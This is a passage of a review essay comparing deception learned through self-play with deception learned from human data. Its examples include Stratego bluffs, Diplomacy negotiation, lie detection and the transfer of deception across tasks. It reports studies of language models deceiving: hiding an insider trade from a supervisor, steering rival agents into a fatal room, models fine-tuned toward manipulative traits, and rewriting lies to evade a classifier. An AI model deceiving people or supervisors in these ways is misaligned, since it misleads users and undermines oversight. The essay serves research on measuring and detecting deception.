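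where the error is the total distance between the listener's beliefs and the truth. Suppose that a house has no garage, and a buyer thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that it has one. If the seller's only message raises this to 90 per cent, the error grows from 0.5 to 0.9 and the score is 0.4. An honest answer that lowers the chance to 10 per cent scores −0.4, and an evasive answer that changes nothing scores zero.

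A language model estimates the listener's beliefs, and Abdulhai and colleagues rescale the scores to run from 0 to 1. The measure correlated more strongly with people's ratings of deception (0.79) than the four alternatives they tried (0.58 to 0.74).

They then trained a Llama model with 8 billion parameters to persuade buyers to view a house, and rewarded it for not misleading them. Its deception score fell from 0.42 to 0.11, a reduction of 74 per cent. The paper's headline figure of 77.6 per cent is measured from a different model, the version of Llama already tuned to follow instructions, which scored 0.49.

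Abdulhai and colleagues say that the penalty did not significantly reduce performance, but the score on the sales task fell from 0.52 to 0.40. Fine-tuning the model on a filtered set of conversations reduced deception to 0.25 and left the sales score at 0.52. The penalty may also have taught the model to avoid awkward questions, since an evasive answer scores better than a lie.

The most useful comparison is between two models whose training differed only in the reward. The model rewarded for sales had a deception score of 0.44, and the one rewarded for low deception scored 0.28. The reward therefore influenced how much the model deceived, as it did in the opposite direction for the Minion. But the reward for sales didn't improve sales, which also ended at 0.40, so the experiment can't show whether a model that learns to sell better also learns to mislead more.

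### Telling an invention from a rare habit

Comparing a model before and after training can show that its behaviour changed. To show that competition caused the change, researchers also need a second model that trains for just as long with a different reward, as in the comparison by Abdulhai and colleagues. Even then, a tactic seen only after training may not be new. As with AlphaStar's checkpoints, the original model might have used it too rarely for it to appear in a limited number of games.

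Researchers could return to the moments when the trained model used the tactic and have the original model respond many times, as with Cicero's promise to England. If the original model sometimes does the same thing, competition selected the tactic. The original model may never produce a whole deception that runs over several nights of Werewolf, even though it often takes each step separately. In that case, at least the combination of steps came from competition.

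The original model might also have learned a tactic from human text without ever using it in play. Researchers could check for this by prompting it to list ways a werewolf might fool a village.

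## Does the source show in the style of the deception?

A program that copies people might deceive like a person, while one that taught itself to play might deceive in ways people find strange. The war board game Stratego is a good test of the second idea because two strong programs learned it from scratch and expert players have commented on how they play.

### DeepNash and three familiar bluffs

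In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10-by-10 board and tries to capture the opponent's Flag. Players see where the enemy's pieces stand but not what they are. A piece attacks by moving onto an enemy piece. This reveals both pieces, and the weaker one leaves the board. The 10 is the strongest piece, but the Spy, the weakest piece that can move, captures it if the Spy is the attacker. A Scout, which ranks 2, can cross several empty squares in one turn. Every other movable piece moves one square at a time, so a Scout can pass for something else only if it does the same.

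DeepMind's program DeepNash learned Stratego from scratch by self-play and doesn't search during play. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes three bluffs from its online games against people.

In one game, DeepNash chased an opponent's 8 with a Scout, as if the Scout were the 10. The opponent lured the Scout toward their Spy, attacked with the Spy, and lost it. In another, DeepNash moved its real 10 so openly that the opponent took it for a weak piece being used to bluff, attacked it with an 8, and lost the 8. In a third, DeepNash brought a Scout close to the opponent's 10, as a player would bring a Spy. This helped DeepNash capture a 5 a few moves later, before the 5 could take the Scout and expose the bluff.

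People recognise all three. Physics Today's *AI researchers solve game theory behind Stratego* (2022) describes DeepNash's tactical decisions as ones "often used by people". Training from scratch can therefore rediscover human tactics, and the rules help to explain why. Suppose a 10 is worth five times as much as a Spy, and the chasing piece is the 10 with probability *p*. Attacking it with the Spy gains 5*p* and loses 1 − *p* on average, so the attack is worthwhile whenever *p* is above 1/6. A player could chase with a weak piece almost five times for every chase with the real 10, and the opponent would still be right to attack, even though they would usually lose the Spy. Any learner that plays enough games can discover this bluff, whether or not it has seen a person use it.

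DeepNash also arranged its pieces much as people do. It nearly always put the Flag on the back row, often behind Bombs, and like strong human players, it rarely put Bombs on the front row. Occasionally it left the Flag without Bombs. Vincent de Boer, a three-time world champion, approves of this because it makes the Flag harder to find.

De Boer was also a consultant on the project. From June 2021 he looked for weaknesses in successive versions of DeepNash, and the developers used his findings to improve it. Human knowledge may therefore have influenced DeepNash's style indirectly, although it had no human games to copy.

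The developers also chose the three bluffs as examples, and they don't report how often DeepNash bluffed. Observers can only pick out bluffs they understand. If DeepNash also had bluffs that no person would think of, those might have looked like mistakes and would be unlikely to appear among the examples. Perolat and colleagues acknowledge that they describe the play as a human observer naturally would. According to Guinness, in *Here’s how a new AI mastered the tricky game of Stratego*, they also consider that words like "bluff" may refer to mental states DeepNash can't have, but a behavioural definition of deception doesn't require mental states.

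### Ataraxos and bluffs that people avoid

Ataraxos also learned from scratch, but it searches during play. Before each move, it samples likely identities for the opponent's hidden pieces and plays out its options. Sokota and colleagues had it play 20 games against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion and the game's most decorated player. Ataraxos won 15, lost 1 and drew 4.

Players said that Ataraxos's style differs from that of top human players. It uses certain bluffs sparingly but uses others that people consider too risky to play. It takes gambles that people consider arrogant because they don't respect the opponent. Its arrangements are less predictable than human ones, and they more often have strong pieces near the front and the Flag in a back corner. It also moves its pieces in ways that make them hard to identify. When it is losing, it stalls and pesters its opponent, which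 some people consider rude.

These are players' impressions, not measured bluffing rates. Sokota and colleagues don't say how many players they asked or which bluffs the players meant. Some of the impressions may reflect how strong Ataraxos is. Players felt it was "preternaturally lucky" because its gambles kept succeeding, but a much stronger player's gambles would succeed more often anyway. A bluff that is too risky for a person may be sound for a program that can handle the position if the bluff fails.

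The difference in strength could also explain why DeepNash looked more human, since it played at about the level of a human expert. Sokota and colleagues point out that DeepNash's online opponents were much weaker than top players, and that in a demonstration at the 2023 world championship it won 19 games and lost 9, losing to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Being hard to read doesn't necessarily mean bluffing a lot. Say that one unknown piece in five could beat a revealed 8, and that a player advances on the 8 with 60 per cent of those strong pieces and with 5 per cent of the weaker ones. The probability that an advancing piece is a real threat is then

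(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 0.75.

The probability would fall to 0.33 if the player bluffed more, advancing with 30 per cent of the weaker pieces. It would also fall, to 0.43, if the player still bluffed at the old rate but advanced with only 15 per cent of the strong pieces. Ataraxos could therefore be hard to read even if it bluffs less than people do, because it may hold its strong pieces back.

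Some of Ataraxos's unpredictability also comes from its designers' choices. Training gave it a bonus for varying how it arranged its pieces, and regularization pulled its choice of moves towards random play. The designers also flip each finished arrangement from left to right at random. A self-taught program without these features might be easier to predict.

The training rules may have encouraged the stalling too. In training, a game ended in a draw after 100 moves without a battle, compared with 200 on the website that hosted the match, so a losing player was more likely to avoid defeat by stalling.

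The two programs also differ from each other. Ataraxos puts Bombs in the two front rows more often than people do, while DeepNash usually kept them off the front row. DeepMind told Sokota and colleagues that DeepNash's code no longer works, so nobody can now compare the two programs' bluffing directly.

Ataraxos's bluffs, at least, can still be counted, because AtaraxosAI's *Ataraxos vs. Pim Niemeijer* contains replays of all 20 games. One could define a bluff as moving an unrevealed piece next to a revealed opposing piece that would beat it, then divide the number of bluffs by the number of chances to make one. If Niemeijer bluffed in 20 of 100 chances and Ataraxos in 10 of 100, the difference would be twice its standard error. That would be fair evidence that these two players differ, but not that people and self-taught programs differ in general.

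### Language models that don't negotiate like the players

If copying people were enough to produce a human style, language models should negotiate much as people do. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) tested this for eight tactics: discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologising, paying compliments, offering reassurance and sharing personal thoughts. The study measures negotiating style rather than lying itself, since a tactic such as reassurance is deceptive from a player who is about to attack but may be sincere from an ally.

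The researchers took 1,000 rounds of negotiation from human games on the website WebDiplomacy and had three small language models each write a reply in place of one player. Another language model marked which tactics each reply contained. The researchers then divided the tactic counts by the number of sentences and averaged the results over the rounds, which gave a profile of eight numbers for each model and for the human players.

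One of their measures of the difference between two profiles is cosine distance, which compares the mix of tactics and ignores the total amount. Take just two tactics, and suppose that people discuss moves at a rate of 0.4 per sentence and build rapport at 0.2. A model with rates of 0.8 and 0.4 has the same mix, so its distance is zero. A model with the rates reversed, 0.2 and 0.4, has a distance of

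1 − (0.4 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.4) / (0.4² + 0.2²) = 0.2.

All three models differed substantially from people. Magistral, the largest, came closest. A version of Llama trained on the reasoning of another model, R1, differed most, especially in how it discussed moves and shared information. All three had trouble matching how people share personal thoughts and reassure each other.

The models used words linked to credibility, commitment and social ties about 1.4 to 2 times as often as people did. Their messages contained many stock phrases, such as "Let us continue to work together". The human players teased each other, hedged and complained. After a bad game against England, one wrote that "as long as they die, I'm content".

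Li and colleagues then fine-tuned the models on 18,420 human messages from rounds that ended in a gain of territory. This brought the models' tactics closer to people's, mainly in rapport, compliments and apologies. The R1-based model, which had started furthest away, improved most. The researchers report cosine figures of 2.2 per cent for this model and 0.7 per cent for Magistral, but don't make clear whether these are reductions or the remaining distances.

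Fine-tuning hardly changed the models' vocabulary. In each model, the gap in social and credibility words changed by about 14 per cent at most, though a note about swapped columns makes it unclear whether the gap grew or shrank.

Some of the remaining difference may come from the study's design. The models trained only on successful rounds, but the comparison used rounds of all kinds, so even a model that copied its training messages perfectly might not match the average player. Another model labeled the messages, and its labels agreed least with those of human experts on personal thoughts, one of the two tactics where the gap persisted. The models also wrote single replies and never made a move, so nobody could check whether they would have kept their promises.

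The result is less surprising given that these models learned from text of every kind and were then trained to be helpful assistants. There was little reason to expect them to sound like Diplomacy players. Cicero's dialogue model, on the other hand, had copied Diplomacy players and repeated their phrases, as one researcher told Lee.

Bargaining over prices gives a similar result. *LLM Rationalis?* compared people with four language models. If a seller will accept anything above $100 and a buyer will pay up to $200, any price in between suits both. The models stuck to offers near the ends of such a range regardless of their bargaining strength, while people adapted to the situation and to what they could infer about the other side. The models occasionally used deceptive tactics but varied their strategies little. An opponent could easily mistake such rigid bargaining for the product of self-play,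 although these models had learned from human text.

### What else shapes the style

Pluribus learned without human games, yet like professionals it avoids limping. It also makes donk bets, which most professionals avoid. One program can therefore use both human and alien tactics, so it is too simple to say that imitation produces the first kind and search the second.

A game's rules determine which deceptions are useful. In Barrage Stratego, each player has 8 pieces instead of 40, and Sokota and colleagues write that good play requires more risk-taking, more bluffing and more "sandbagging" (hiding one's strength). Their Barrage program, trained with the same techniques, beat three of the four top-ranked players. They also used these techniques for Hanabi, a card game in which all players share one score, so misleading a partner would only hurt the team.

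The available actions limit the forms deception can take. A Stratego player can mislead only by placing and moving pieces, so people and programs are likely to arrive at some of the same bluffs. A negotiator can flatter, threaten or invent an alibi, which leaves much more room for differences in style. Developers can also restrict the actions. DeepNash discards its least likely moves before it plays, so it would never play a bluff that training had made very unlikely. The learning method also seemed to matter in Leduc hold'em, where CFR bluffed more often than DQN although neither had learned from human play.

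An imitator's style also depends on whom it copies. The Diplomacy messages came from games that included several experienced players, and Li and colleagues kept only the rounds that went well. Models trained on beginners' messages, or on rounds that ended badly, would have learned a different but equally human style. Human style can also change. If Stratego players start to copy the risky bluffs they have seen from Ataraxos, those bluffs will no longer distinguish it from people.

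Later training can make an agent less like the people it learned from. Two of the three models in the Diplomacy study are versions of Llama with 8 billion parameters, but the one trained on R1's reasoning was much less like the human players. Li and colleagues suggest that its focus on mathematics and programming is the cause. Developers can also keep an agent close to human play, as DeepMind did by penalising AlphaStar for departing from it. Without such a constraint, even an agent's language can change. Facebook's negotiating networks drifted away from English when they trained together.

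## Does a deceptive skill carry over to new opponents and new tasks?

A bluff that works in training may fail against an unfamiliar opponent, in another game, or in a task that isn't a game. An agent's skill (how well it misleads others when it tries) and its tendency (how often it tries) can also carry over separately. For example, a professional poker player can be a superb bluffer and never lie to friends.

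### What an equilibrium strategy guarantees

In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy is safe against every opponent, including those the agent never met in training. At equilibrium the opponent is already playing a best reply, so switching to another strategy can't raise the opponent's average winnings or lower the agent's. In Kuhn poker, a first player who follows an equilibrium strategy loses at most 1/18 of a chip per hand on average against any opponent.

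The guarantee sets a minimum, and an agent that adapts can often do better. Suppose the opponent folds every queen to a bet but otherwise plays perfectly. A first player who bets every king and one jack in three still loses 1/18 per hand, because they win more often with bluffs but win less with kings. If this player noticed the folding and bet every jack, they would win 1/18 per hand instead.

In large games, trained agents only approximate an equilibrium, so they can have weaknesses that few opponents find. In *No-Press Diplomacy from Scratch*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, DORA, to play Diplomacy without messages, using self-play and no human data. Players can still mislead each other in this version because they reveal their moves simultaneously and a unit's position can suggest the wrong target. The researchers measured scores rather than feints, so their results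 apply to whole strategies, including any feints.

In a two-player version, France against Austria, DORA scored 87 per cent over 26 games against top human players, or 78 per cent after a correction for luck. Bakhtin and colleagues then trained another program solely to beat DORA, whose strategy stayed fixed, and the new program won 90.5 per cent of the time. Beating top human players is therefore weak evidence that a strategy will do well against every opponent.

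Search can introduce weaknesses of its own. When the Stratego program Ataraxos searches, it simulates both players with its own move network, and a KL penalty keeps its choice close to what that network would have played anyway. Sokota and colleagues measured what happens without this penalty:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2,095 |
| Search with the penalty | 2,218 |
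| Search without the penalty | 1,733 |

Without the penalty, searching was much worse than not searching. Sokota and colleagues explain that the search then "overfits to idiosyncrasies of the move network". For example, if the simulated opponent always retreated when an unknown piece approached, the search would learn to advance with weak pieces every time. A real opponent who didn't retreat would capture them.

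With the penalty, Ataraxos's play carried over well to people, although it had never seen a human game. It won its match against Pim Niemeijer and 38 of 40 games against visitors to the 2025 world championship. It also won at least 97 of 100 games against each of five older Stratego programs. So in a purely competitive two-player game, an agent doesn't need human examples to learn bluffs that work on humans.

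### More players and shared interests

The guarantee fails with three or more players, because an opponent's mistake may hurt both that opponent and the agent while a third player gains.

Shared interests create a further problem, since a game can have several incompatible equilibria. Suppose two allies in Diplomacy want to capture a province, which requires one to attack and the other to support it. Either division of roles is an equilibrium. But an agent that has always attacked will fail with a partner that has also always attacked, even though each played perfectly with its usual partner.

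DORA had this problem in the seven-player game. Bakhtin and colleagues trained a new version from scratch, then ran games in which one agent played against six copies of another. One of the opponents, SearchBot, had learned from human games. If all the players in a game were equally strong, each would average 14.3 per cent of the score.

| Single agent | Six opponents | Single agent's score |
|---|---|---|
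| DORA | SearchBot | 11.0% |
| SearchBot | DORA | 1.1% |
| DORA | DORA from a second training run | 7.5% |
| DORA from a second training run | DORA | 3.2% |

The first two rows suggest that DORA had learned conventions that don't work with human-style players. The other two rows show that the problem also arises between DORA agents. The two agents were trained the same way and differed only in their random seeds, yet each did badly among copies of the other. Six identical agents also have a natural advantage over an outsider because they already coordinate well.

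The problem doesn't arise in some games with many players. Pluribus beat professionals at six-player poker without training on human data, probably because poker players have little reason to cooperate.

### Self-play that stays close to human play

An agent that starts from human data can still become incompatible with people. In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested an agent that began by imitating people and then improved through ordinary self-play. Its moves became less and less like human moves during self-play.

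Diplodocus uses the same kind of KL penalty as Cicero's planner throughout self-play. When predicting other players' moves, it draws the strength of the penalty, λ, at random from a range, so that some simulated players follow human habits closely and others mostly pursue points. It uses a low λ for its own moves.

This can make Diplodocus much more likely to betray an ally than the players it models, even though the penalty helps it predict what people will do. In the earlier example, people attack an ally 10 per cent of the time, and the attack scores 0.1 more than keeping the peace. With λ = 0.1, the highest value in its usual range, the formula gives the attack a probability of 23 per cent. With λ = 0.0001, which Diplodocus uses for its own moves after the first turn, the attack is practically certain.

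Bakhtin and colleagues tested their agents in a tournament of 200 games with 62 people. Each game had one program and six humans, who didn't know which player was the program. Two versions of Diplodocus averaged 27 and 26 per cent of the score, ranking first and third among the 43 players with at least five games. DORA averaged 13 per cent and came 32nd. The standard errors were 3 to 4 points, so the lead over DORA is convincing, but we can't conclude that Diplodocus is better than the best humans.

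Three expert players also reviewed the games without knowing which agent was which, and each chose a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with. An agent that people want as an ally has more chances to betray them, so human data can help a deceptive skill carry over to human opponents even if the agent learned none of its deceptive moves from that data.

### Taking a bluff to another game

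Ataraxos can't use its Stratego bluffs in a card game. Its move network takes the squares of a Stratego board as input and outputs a piece to move and its destination, so it can't process a hand of cards. When Sokota and colleagues reused their method for Barrage Stratego, Hanabi and *dou dizhu*, a Chinese card game in which two players team up against a third, they trained new networks for each game, so the learned bluffs did not carry over.

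Learning from people wouldn't have removed this limit, since AlphaStar's imitator learned from human games and can't play cards either. Both programs can play only one game because each was trained only on that game.

A language model can attempt any game whose rules fit into a prompt, so researchers can train it on one game and test it on another. Liu, Yu and colleagues (*SPIRAL*, 2025) trained copies of a small model, Qwen3-4B-Base, by self-play on tic-tac-toe, Kuhn poker or a simple negotiation game, then tested each copy on games it hadn't practised. One of these was Truth and Deception, in which one player knows which of two statements is true and tries to get the other player to choose the false one.

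Against a fixed opponent, Gemini 2.0 Flash, the untrained model won 50 per cent of these games and the copy trained on Kuhn poker won 82 per cent. Most of this gain probably came from learning to follow rules and reason through a game, rather than to bluff. The copy trained on tic-tac-toe, which has no hidden information and no bluffing, won 80 per cent. A standard version of the model, already tuned to follow instructions, won 76 per cent without any of this training.

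When the three specialists played Truth and Deception against each other, the poker specialist did worst, with a win rate of 45 per cent. The negotiation specialist won 56 per cent, perhaps because it had practised persuading an opponent in words. A win rate doesn't measure only skill at lying if a model sometimes has to spot the lie rather than tell it.

### One model, many settings

Language models deceive in many settings without training for each one. Merrill and Srivastava found deception in a card game, a maze, investment advice, car sales and job negotiations. To look for a common mechanism inside their four models, they used only one of the settings to select a small set of attention heads, the components that determine which earlier words a model draws on. Changing the activity of these heads, fewer than 10 per cent of the total, made the models less likely to commit to deception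 in the other settings too. This suggests that the models partly reuse the same mechanism to deceive in different settings.

A model that deceives in one task may be fairly honest in another. Abdulhai and colleagues compared eight models on four tasks: selling a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for charity, and dividing items as in *Deal or No Deal*. Their score measures how far a conversation moves the listener's beliefs away from the truth. An instruction-tuned Llama model with 8 billion parameters scored 0.49 when selling a house and 0.13 when giving nutrition advice, while a Mistral model scored 0.30 when selling a house and 0.61 when giving nutrition advice.

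These scores may also overstate how common deception is. If Abdulhai and colleagues rescaled them in the simplest way, a score of 0.5 means no change in belief, and a lower score means the listener learned something. In that case, none of the eight models misled its partner on average in the task of dividing items, where the highest score was 0.48.

A small change in the prompt can make the same model, with the same skill, more or less likely to deceive. In *Four Bridges*, Casey, Simeone and colleagues (2026) placed four language models in a game with four rooms. Three rooms contain food. A model alone in a food room gets two points, two models sharing one get a point each, and larger groups get nothing. A model that enters the fourth room, the "death room", loses a point. Only one model knows which room this is. Nobody tells it to deceive, and it can get the full two points honestly by warning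 the others and agreeing on who goes where.

Even so, the informed model deceived in 73 per cent of all runs. GPT-5.6 Terra deceived in 6 per cent of its 49 runs, while Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.6 deceived in every run. Casey and colleagues define deception broadly, to include keeping quiet. In 69 per cent of its runs, Grok 4.6 stayed silent or went along with a plan that put another agent in the death room. Claude Opus 5 was more active, proposing the death room to another agent in 90 per cent of its runs.

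When the prompt told all four agents that one of them knew the location of the death room, deception fell sharply in six of the eight models, possibly because the other agents were now more likely to catch it. Telling the informed agent that the room was permanently fatal changed the behaviour of only one model. How often a model deceives in one game is therefore a poor guide to how often it will deceive in even a slightly different version.

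In an experiment outside games, Scheurer and colleagues had GPT-4 act as an investment manager, and it hid an insider trade from its supervisor. Shkolnikov warns against concluding that the model had a deceptive goal of its own. Scheurer's team sampled its output with considerable randomness, and each evasive step became part of the text the model then continued, so one chance evasion could lead to more. The experiment shows that GPT-4 could deceive in this way in an office setting, but it is weaker evidence of a general tendency.

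### Training in one setting and testing in another

Ying and colleagues also tested whether the strategies their bidding agents wrote for themselves in one scenario worked in nine new ones. Before developing a strategy, the agents won between 11 and 22 per cent of the new bids. When the researchers encouraged deception as the agents developed their strategies, those based on Gemini and Qwen won all of the new bids. When the researchers encouraged honesty instead, the Qwen agents won 67 per cent.

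The evidence is too weak to support Ying and colleagues' conclusion that deception is a "meta-skill" that works in any context, whereas honesty has to fit the situation. All ten scenarios were bidding contests, and the models' weights never changed, so only written advice carried over. Advice to claim that you meet every requirement will work on almost any client who can't check. The difference between Qwen's two results may also be luck. If the agent bid once in each scenario, it won nine bids with one strategy and six with the other, and chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in five.

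There is better evidence that training can spread the tendency to deceive. For example, Hu and colleagues found that honesty dropped after training on wrong mathematics answers. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which reviews such research, reports that misaligned examples can reduce honest behaviour by more than 20 per cent even when they make up 1 per cent of the training data.

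Training a model towards an unpleasant personality has a similar effect. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026) fine-tuned models towards narcissism, psychopathy or Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate people). On a separate deception task, these models told an average of 1.44 deceptive lies, compared with 1.03 for the original models. The narcissistic models lied most, averaging 1.62, and the Machiavellian ones averaged 1.43. These figures don't measure how convincing the lies were, so they are evidence of a greater tendency to deceive but not of greater skill.

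Honesty can carry over as well. In their game, Casey and colleagues tested Qwen3.6-27B with two existing methods for making models more honest. Steering, which shifts the model's internal activity in a direction associated with honesty while it runs, reduced deception to zero. Training the model to stay honest while its inputs are disturbed in ways meant to make it lie left deception in 6 per cent of runs. Each version had only 49 runs, so the true rate of deception under steering could still be several per cent.

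General training to follow instructions does not reliably reduce deception. Abdulhai and colleagues found that the instruction-tuned version of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model misled listeners less than the base version when giving nutrition advice (0.33 versus 0.52), but far more when selling a house (0.67 versus 0.20). When they later penalised deception directly, they trained and tested the model only on house sales, so the improvement may not extend to other tasks.

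### Comparing the two sources directly

No study seems to have taught one agent to deceive through self-play and another through human examples, then tested both on the same new task. The closest comparison is *SPIRAL*, in which Liu and colleagues trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Base by self-play on their three games and another to imitate 25,000 expert games. On eight tests of mathematics and general reasoning, the self-play copy averaged 44.5 per cent, the imitator 39.7 and the original model 34.0. With a Llama model, self-play beat imitation by less than one point.

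This is some evidence that self-play teaches reasoning that carries over better, but it reveals little about deception. None of the eight tests involves misleading anyone, and the expert games came from a larger language model, not from people. The self-play copy had also learned from human text before it played any games, so any bluff it used in a new task could have come from that text.

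## Is deception from one source harder to detect?

Detecting deception can mean judging whether a particular bet or message is deceptive, recognising that an agent's policy is deceptive, or finding signs of deception in the agent's internal computation. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others. In Kuhn poker, for example, a player can know that the opponent bluffs with a third of their jacks and still be unable to tell whether the current bet is a bluff.

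### Why an equilibrium bluff is hard to spot

At equilibrium, a player who holds the queen and faces a bet loses one chip on average whether they call or fold, so knowing the bluffing rate does not improve their average result. They also cannot identify a bluff from the bet itself, because a bet with a jack looks the same as a bet with a king.

Bigger bets can leave even more doubt. Suppose a player has either an unbeatable hand or a worthless one and bets *B* into a pot of *P*. A caller wins *P* + *B* against a bluff and loses *B* otherwise, so calling is exactly as good as folding when the share of bluffs, *q*, satisfies

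*q*(*P* + *B*) = (1 − *q*)*B*, which gives *q* = *B* / (*P* + 2*B*).

In Kuhn poker the pot is two chips and the bet is one, so *q* is 1/4. If the bet is twice the pot, *q* is 2/5. Libratus used "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which were not then part of top-level poker. In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), Noam Brown recalls that the professionals struggled to tell whether Libratus was bluffing.

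A reliable sign of bluffing would be very valuable. If the player with the queen in Kuhn poker could recognise every bluff, they would call the bluffs and fold to the kings, averaging 1/4 × 2 − 3/4 × 1 = −0.25 chips instead of −1. This situation comes up in 2/9 of hands, so the sign would be worth 1/6 of a chip per hand, three times what the second player normally wins.

Copied bluffs could contain such signs. Imagine that players can bet either 1 chip or 1.01 chips, and that people choose the odd amount for 60 per cent of their bluffs but only 20 per cent of their bets with a king. An imitator that sees the cards in the records will copy this habit, because the habit helps it predict what people do. When the odd amount appears, the chance of a bluff is

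(0.25 × 0.6) / (0.25 × 0.6 + 0.75 × 0.2) = 0.5,

and calling with the queen breaks even (ignoring the extra hundredth of a chip). An opponent who notices the habit loses 0.7 chips on average with the queen instead of 1.

Self-play tends to remove habits like this. The training opponent learns to call the odd amount more often, so the habit starts to lose. But self-play can't remove a sign that the training opponent never sees. If a program takes longer to choose a bluff than to bet a strong hand, and its training games had no clock, a person could spot the bluff from the delay. An agent can also be hard to read without bluffing much. Ataraxos, for example, may be hard to read because it holds back its strong pieces.

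### Catching lies in Diplomacy

Words offer more clues to deception than bets do, but people seem to use them poorly. In 2020, Peskov and co-authors published the messages from twelve Diplomacy games in which senders marked their own lies and recipients marked the messages they suspected. Senders marked 842 of the 17,289 messages as lies, or about 5 per cent. Recipients caught only a fifth of the lies, and a quarter of their suspicions were correct.

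Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used these messages to test CTRL-D, a method that looks for proposals that are too good to be true. CTRL-D first translates a message into the moves that the sender proposes for both players. It then uses Cicero's value function, which estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves, to calculate three numbers:

- The *bait* is how much the recipient would gain by accepting the proposal, if the sender kept their side of it.
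- The *switch* is how much the recipient would lose if they accepted and the sender then broke the promise.
- The *edge* is how much a sender who broke the promise would gain from the recipient's having accepted.

In one example, Austria asks Italy to support its unit in Serbia against a Turkish attack. If Austria is sincere, Italy does better by helping than by attacking Vienna, by a margin of 0.054 (the bait). If Austria instead attacks Trieste, Italy ends up 0.102 worse off than if Austria had kept its word. A treacherous Austria gains 0.011 from Italy's help.

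A small neural network combines these numbers with a numerical summary of the message's wording to estimate the probability that the message is a lie. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested it on 1,000 messages, including 80 lies. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are lies, and recall is the share of lies that the detector flags.

| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Human recipients | 25.2% | 20.3% |
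| Neural network by Peskov and co-authors | 26.3% | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1, asked for a direct judgement | 9.5% | 55.1% |
| CTRL-D | 95.0% | 23.8% |
| CTRL-D, with translation errors corrected by hand | 96.0% | 30.0% |
| CTRL-D, only on messages that propose moves | 86.8% | 41.3% |

CTRL-D detected about as many lies as people did, but only one of the 20 messages it flagged was not a lie. With so few flagged messages, its true precision could be as low as 75 per cent. Llama flagged almost half of all messages, and its precision was barely better than the 8 per cent expected from random flagging.

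CTRL-D detects an incentive to betray, which an honest player may not act on. In the one false alarm, Germany kept its promise not to interfere with a Russian manoeuvre, though it could have gained by breaking it.

Of the 61 lies that CTRL-D missed, 41 contained no moves that it could translate. Cicero's excuse about its girlfriend would cause the same problem, because bait, switch and edge are undefined for a phone call. CTRL-D could at least compare Cicero's promise to defend England with the possible moves. So CTRL-D should work better on lies about plans than on lies in small talk, whether the liar is a person, a planner or an imitator.

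Wongkamjan and colleagues also ran CTRL-D on a collection of games that included both people and Cicero. It flagged 1.4 per cent of the messages, and human reviewers who compared promises with final orders agreed with 73 per cent of the flags. The results don't separate Cicero's messages from people's, so they can't show whose lies were easier to catch.

### Making lies look true

*Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (Pfründer, Loconte and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that language models' lies do not contain the same verbal cues as human lies, even though the models learned to write from people.

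Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish true from made-up accounts of personal events, and it was 78 per cent accurate. They then gave people and the language model Llama 3.3 statements that the classifier had labelled correctly with at least 80 per cent confidence. They asked each participant to rewrite one statement so that the classifier changed its label, while keeping the meaning and approximate length. Participants had up to ten attempts and saw the classifier's label after each. The analysis covered 501 sets of attempts, 223 by people and 278 by Llama.

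| Task | People succeeded | Llama succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Make a lie look true | 52.7% | 90.6% |
| Make a truth look like a lie | 52.2% | 4.2% |

When the task was to make a lie look true, Llama lowered the classifier's confidence in its original label by an average of 59 percentage points, and people lowered it by 39. When the task was to make a truth look false, Llama lowered it by 9 points and people by 34. The interaction between attacker and direction had a partial eta squared of 0.26, meaning that it accounted for 26 per cent of the variation left after removing the other effects in the analysis. This is large for an experiment of this kind.

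When people rewrote a lie to look true, they added the kinds of detail that real memories tend to contain and used fewer words about thinking. When they rewrote a truth to look like a lie, they did the reverse. Llama added such detail and removed words about thinking in both cases.

Much of Llama's success may therefore come from the rewriting itself. When Pfründer and colleagues asked it to paraphrase the lies without mentioning deception, 35 per cent passed as true after one attempt, compared with 54 per cent when they asked it to make the lies look true. Anyone who asks a chatbot to tidy up a false statement might fool this classifier by accident.

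Pfründer and colleagues suggest that training for helpful and honest answers has left the model with a poor grasp of how lies sound. This is only a hypothesis, since they didn't compare the model before and after that training. Another possibility is that Llama's polished style happens to resemble what this one classifier labels as truthful. The experiment does show that text from a model trained on human writing need not keep the cues that give human liars away. But because people wrote the original lies, it doesn't show how detectable a lie is when the model makes it up.

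### Recognising a deceptive policy

Learning an agent's bluffing rate from its play takes many observations. Suppose we want to tell a Kuhn poker player who bluffs with a third of their jacks from one who bluffs with half. After 32 jacks, the standard error of the observed rate is about 1/12, so the difference of 1/6 is two standard errors. The player who acts first gets a jack in a third of hands, so this takes about 100 hands.

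An opponent at the table would need longer to recognise a bluffing policy, because they see the card only if they call, so successful bluffs stay hidden. A researcher with the program can give it a jack and read off the probability of a bet without watching any games. A self-taught bluffing policy can therefore be completely open to inspection even though no single bluff can be detected from the betting. No one can list everything a language model might say in every situation, so recognising its policy depends more on samples of its behaviour.

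Wongkamjan and colleagues had the human players in the games with Cicero mark messages they thought were lies. The players suspected 14.4 per cent of Cicero's messages but only 7.1 per cent of those from other people, even though people broke more commitments than Cicero did. The players could also reliably tell which player was Cicero, so they may have been reacting to a machine rather than to dishonesty. But broken commitments are only one type of deception, and some of the messages they suspected may have been false statements that didn't promise a move.

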